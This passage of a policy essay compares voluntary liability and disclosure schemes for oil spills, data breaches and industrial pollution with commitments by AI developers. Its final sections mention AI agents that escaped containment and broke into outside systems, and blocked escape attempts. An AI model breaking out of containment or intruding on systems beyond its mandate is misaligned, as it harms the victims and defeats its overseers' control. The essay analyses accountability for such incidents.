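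The 1969 agreement, TOVALOP, limited what a tanker owner had to pay to $100 for each gross ton of the ship's size, up to $10 million. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's volume.) For a tanker of 95,000 gross tons, about the size of the Exxon Valdez, the limit was $9.5 million. Exxon spent more than $2 billion cleaning up after that ship ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The original agreement also covered only clean-up, so a fisherman who lost his catch had no claim under it. Cargo owners added a second layer of compensation called CRISTAL, and the tanker owners later adopted a supplement to TOVALOP.

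Liability limits were kept low partly to get everyone to join, because insurers would not cover unlimited liability. TOVALOP's founders also meant it to be temporary. The first treaty, the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, came into force in 1975 and replaced TOVALOP in the countries that ratified it, 32 of them by 1977. Elsewhere the voluntary scheme still applied. In 1978 the owners rewrote it to follow the treaty's main terms, so a country that was slow to ratify still got something close to the treaty's protection. Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP* describes the negotiations, which took some 18 months.

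The United States never joined the treaties. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which set the liability limit for large tankers at $1,200 per gross ton and has since allowed it to rise. For the same ship of 95,000 tons, that came to $114 million. An owner loses the limit if gross negligence caused the spill, or if it knew of the spill and failed to report it as the law required. Prompt reporting therefore protects the owner from a much larger bill. California's SB 53 fines AI developers for failing to report but does not reward them in this way for reporting.

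TOVALOP had lost most of its purpose by the 1990s. Its members voted in November 1996 to end it, and it lapsed on 20 February 1997. The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF* notes that a revised treaty with considerably higher limits had come into force the year before. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) reported that owners thought the voluntary schemes were no longer necessary or worth the money, though an insurer warned that nobody was sure what would happen next. The companies that pay for a voluntary scheme can vote to end it, and in this case the people most exposed were those in countries that had neither joined a treaty nor passed their own law.

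The treaties now offer far more. In countries that have joined every layer of the system, victims of one spill can receive up to 750 million SDR, according to the IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2018). The SDR is an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund, and the sum is worth roughly $1 billion.

Tanker owners have since made another voluntary commitment that goes beyond what the law requires. Under an agreement called STOPIA 2006, the owners of small tankers bear up to 20 million SDR of the cost of a spill, while the treaty limit for the smallest ships is 4.5 million. Skuld's *STOPIA 2006* explains that the agreement is legally binding and that, with rare exceptions, ships enter it automatically when they take out insurance with one of the main clubs. Victims keep all their rights under the treaties, whatever happens to the agreement.

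### Laws that make companies tell the victims

California's data breach law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws usually require a company to tell people when somebody has stolen certain personal data about them, such as a social security number. The aim is to let victims protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and to embarrass companies into better security.

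States passed data breach disclosure laws in different years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare identity theft in states that had a law with theft in states that did not yet have one. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

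The effect is real but small. Romanosky and colleagues cite an estimate that breaches cause up to 35% of known identity thefts, which would mean the laws prevented at most about 2% of all identity theft. This isn't surprising, because many identity thefts have nothing to do with breaches, and a letter helps only if the victim reads it and acts in time. The study couldn't measure any other benefits victims got from being notified.

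These laws also depend on companies reporting their own breaches. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and said nothing for a year, until a new chief executive disclosed the breach. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The duty to notify did not prevent the cover-up, but it made it expensive and gave prosecutors and attorneys general a specific obligation to enforce.

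Late notices are a more ordinary problem. US federal rules on health data allow 60 days for notifying patients. Presence Health, a hospital group in Illinois, took more than 100 days to notify 836 patients whose records had gone missing in 2013, and paid $475,000. Legal deadlines can also be too long to help, since OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal and would have met the 60-day limit with a month to spare.

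Outsiders can't count the breaches that nobody discloses, so Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies had announced with attacks that companies had kept quiet about and somebody else later revealed. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month after a company announced an attack, and by about 3.6% when outsiders exposed one. Some of the larger fall was probably punishment for the silence, but Amir and colleagues also took it as a sign that managers had held back the more serious attacks. They estimate that managers disclosed an attack only once investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened.

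Listed companies were supposed to disclose material attacks throughout this time, so the finding suggests that a reporting law does not end silence. Managers had discretion over what counted as "material", much as AI developers have over what counts as "serious" or "critical". The estimate also fits how several AI incidents became public. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in five days after the victim announced it, and Google commented when a newspaper contacted it.

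### Which companies act on their promises

Most of this research tests whether a programme worked on average. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which companies follow through on their commitments and under what legal conditions. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under one of its policies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive most or all of the punitive part of a fine when a company finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company also commits to policing itself in future.

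Plants were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through.

The two results about pressure are compatible because they concern different kinds of pressure. A company that is inspected often knows that somebody would notice a lapse and that its rivals face the same scrutiny. Under a direct threat, some companies sign only to make the threat go away. On this evidence, a pledge made under government pressure is a poor guide to what companies will do, unless the same government keeps inspecting them afterwards. The White House got companies to sign the Accord but arranged no inspections.

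Short and Toffel also found that companies with bad records are the least likely to honour self-regulation. Regulators are tempted to use it on these companies because they have struggled to control them.

In a companion study of the same policy, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies which reported their own violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators were therefore justified in shifting their attention away from these companies. Members of Responsible Care got similar relief without earning it. The difference may lie in what companies had to do to qualify. A careless company is unlikely to take the risk of confessing a specific violation to a regulator, but it can join a trade association by paying a fee. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's disclosure of break-ins that nobody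 else had noticed is better evidence about the company than its signature on the Accord.

Reviews of voluntary environmental programmes are mostly critical. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported their conclusion under a headline that such programmes fall short of expectations. The article recommends, among other things, that programmes set specific and challenging goals.

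Specific goals may not be enough either. The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut certain toxic releases by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Li and colleagues list four studies that found it reduced pollution and three that did not. The disagreement is largely about how to account for companies choosing whether to join, which also made Responsible Care hard to assess.

### What carries over to AI

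Every study of Responsible Care's effect on emissions uses data that plants were legally required to report. Since 1987, plants above a certain size have had to disclose their toxic releases whether or not they had joined the program, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". This is now true of AI, where researchers scoring companies on the 2023 White House commitments had to rely on what the companies chose to publish because no neutral record existed.

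| Event | What outsiders can see | What the law makes the company report |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spill | The slick, the ship, and samples that can be matched to its cargo | The spill itself |
| Toxic emissions in the US | Little without instruments | Yearly amounts from each plant |
| Theft of personal data | Sometimes fraud, or stolen data on sale | A notice to the people affected, if the data is of a listed kind |
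| Break-in by an AI agent | Traces on the victim's systems, if the victim looks | Only events above a high threshold, where a law applies |

Of the three, oil spills are the least like AI incidents. The owner of a wrecked tanker is easy to identify, but Hugging Face spent a week not knowing whose agents had attacked it, and the Australian agency didn't notice its intruder at all. An AI version of TOVALOP, in which developers paid for clean-up regardless of fault, would be a large improvement for victims who knew which developer to ask. It wouldn't help the others unless developers also promised to notify them. Insurers would also need a way to set limits and premiums. A ship's tonnage gives a rough idea of how much oil it can spill, but there is no comparable figure for the damage an agent with internet access can do.

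Data breaches are a closer parallel to AI incidents. Intruders often leave few traces, the company's own records hold most of the evidence, and managers have reasons to keep quiet. However, a company that loses customer data is usually a victim of the attack as well. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a system is responsible for the intruder and holds the transcript of what it did. The developer therefore has more information than a hacked company, and more to lose by sharing it.

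The accident findings from the chemical industry suggest that AI developers are more likely to keep promises about containment than promises to notify and compensate victims. An escaped agent may attack its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did, so developers have good reason to keep containment promises even without a law. Notifying and compensating victims mostly benefits other people, and Responsible Care did worst where that was true. This is an inference from one industry, but it is consistent with the AI cases so far, in which developers repaired their test environments much more readily than they discussed compensation.

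The AI industry resembles nuclear power in one way that favours self-regulation. It has few leading companies, and each suffers when another has an accident. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had been caught, which is the kind of informal pressure that Responsible Care's designers hoped for. But AI has no regulator to which the industry's own body could pass its findings. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping its information-sharing channel separate from compulsory reporting, whereas the nuclear institute's members listened to it partly because it was willing to go to the commission.

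Even with better records, researchers would find AI promises difficult to evaluate. King and Lenox chose not to measure safety by accidents because they are too rare to be a useful measure for any one company. A law that collects reports only of disasters has the same problem, and a count of smaller events, such as blocked escape attempts, would be more useful for comparing developers. Almost every leading developer has also signed the same few commitments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves almost no outside firms for comparison. If incidents fell after 2026, it would be hard to tell whether the pledges, the lawsuits or better engineering caused the decline.
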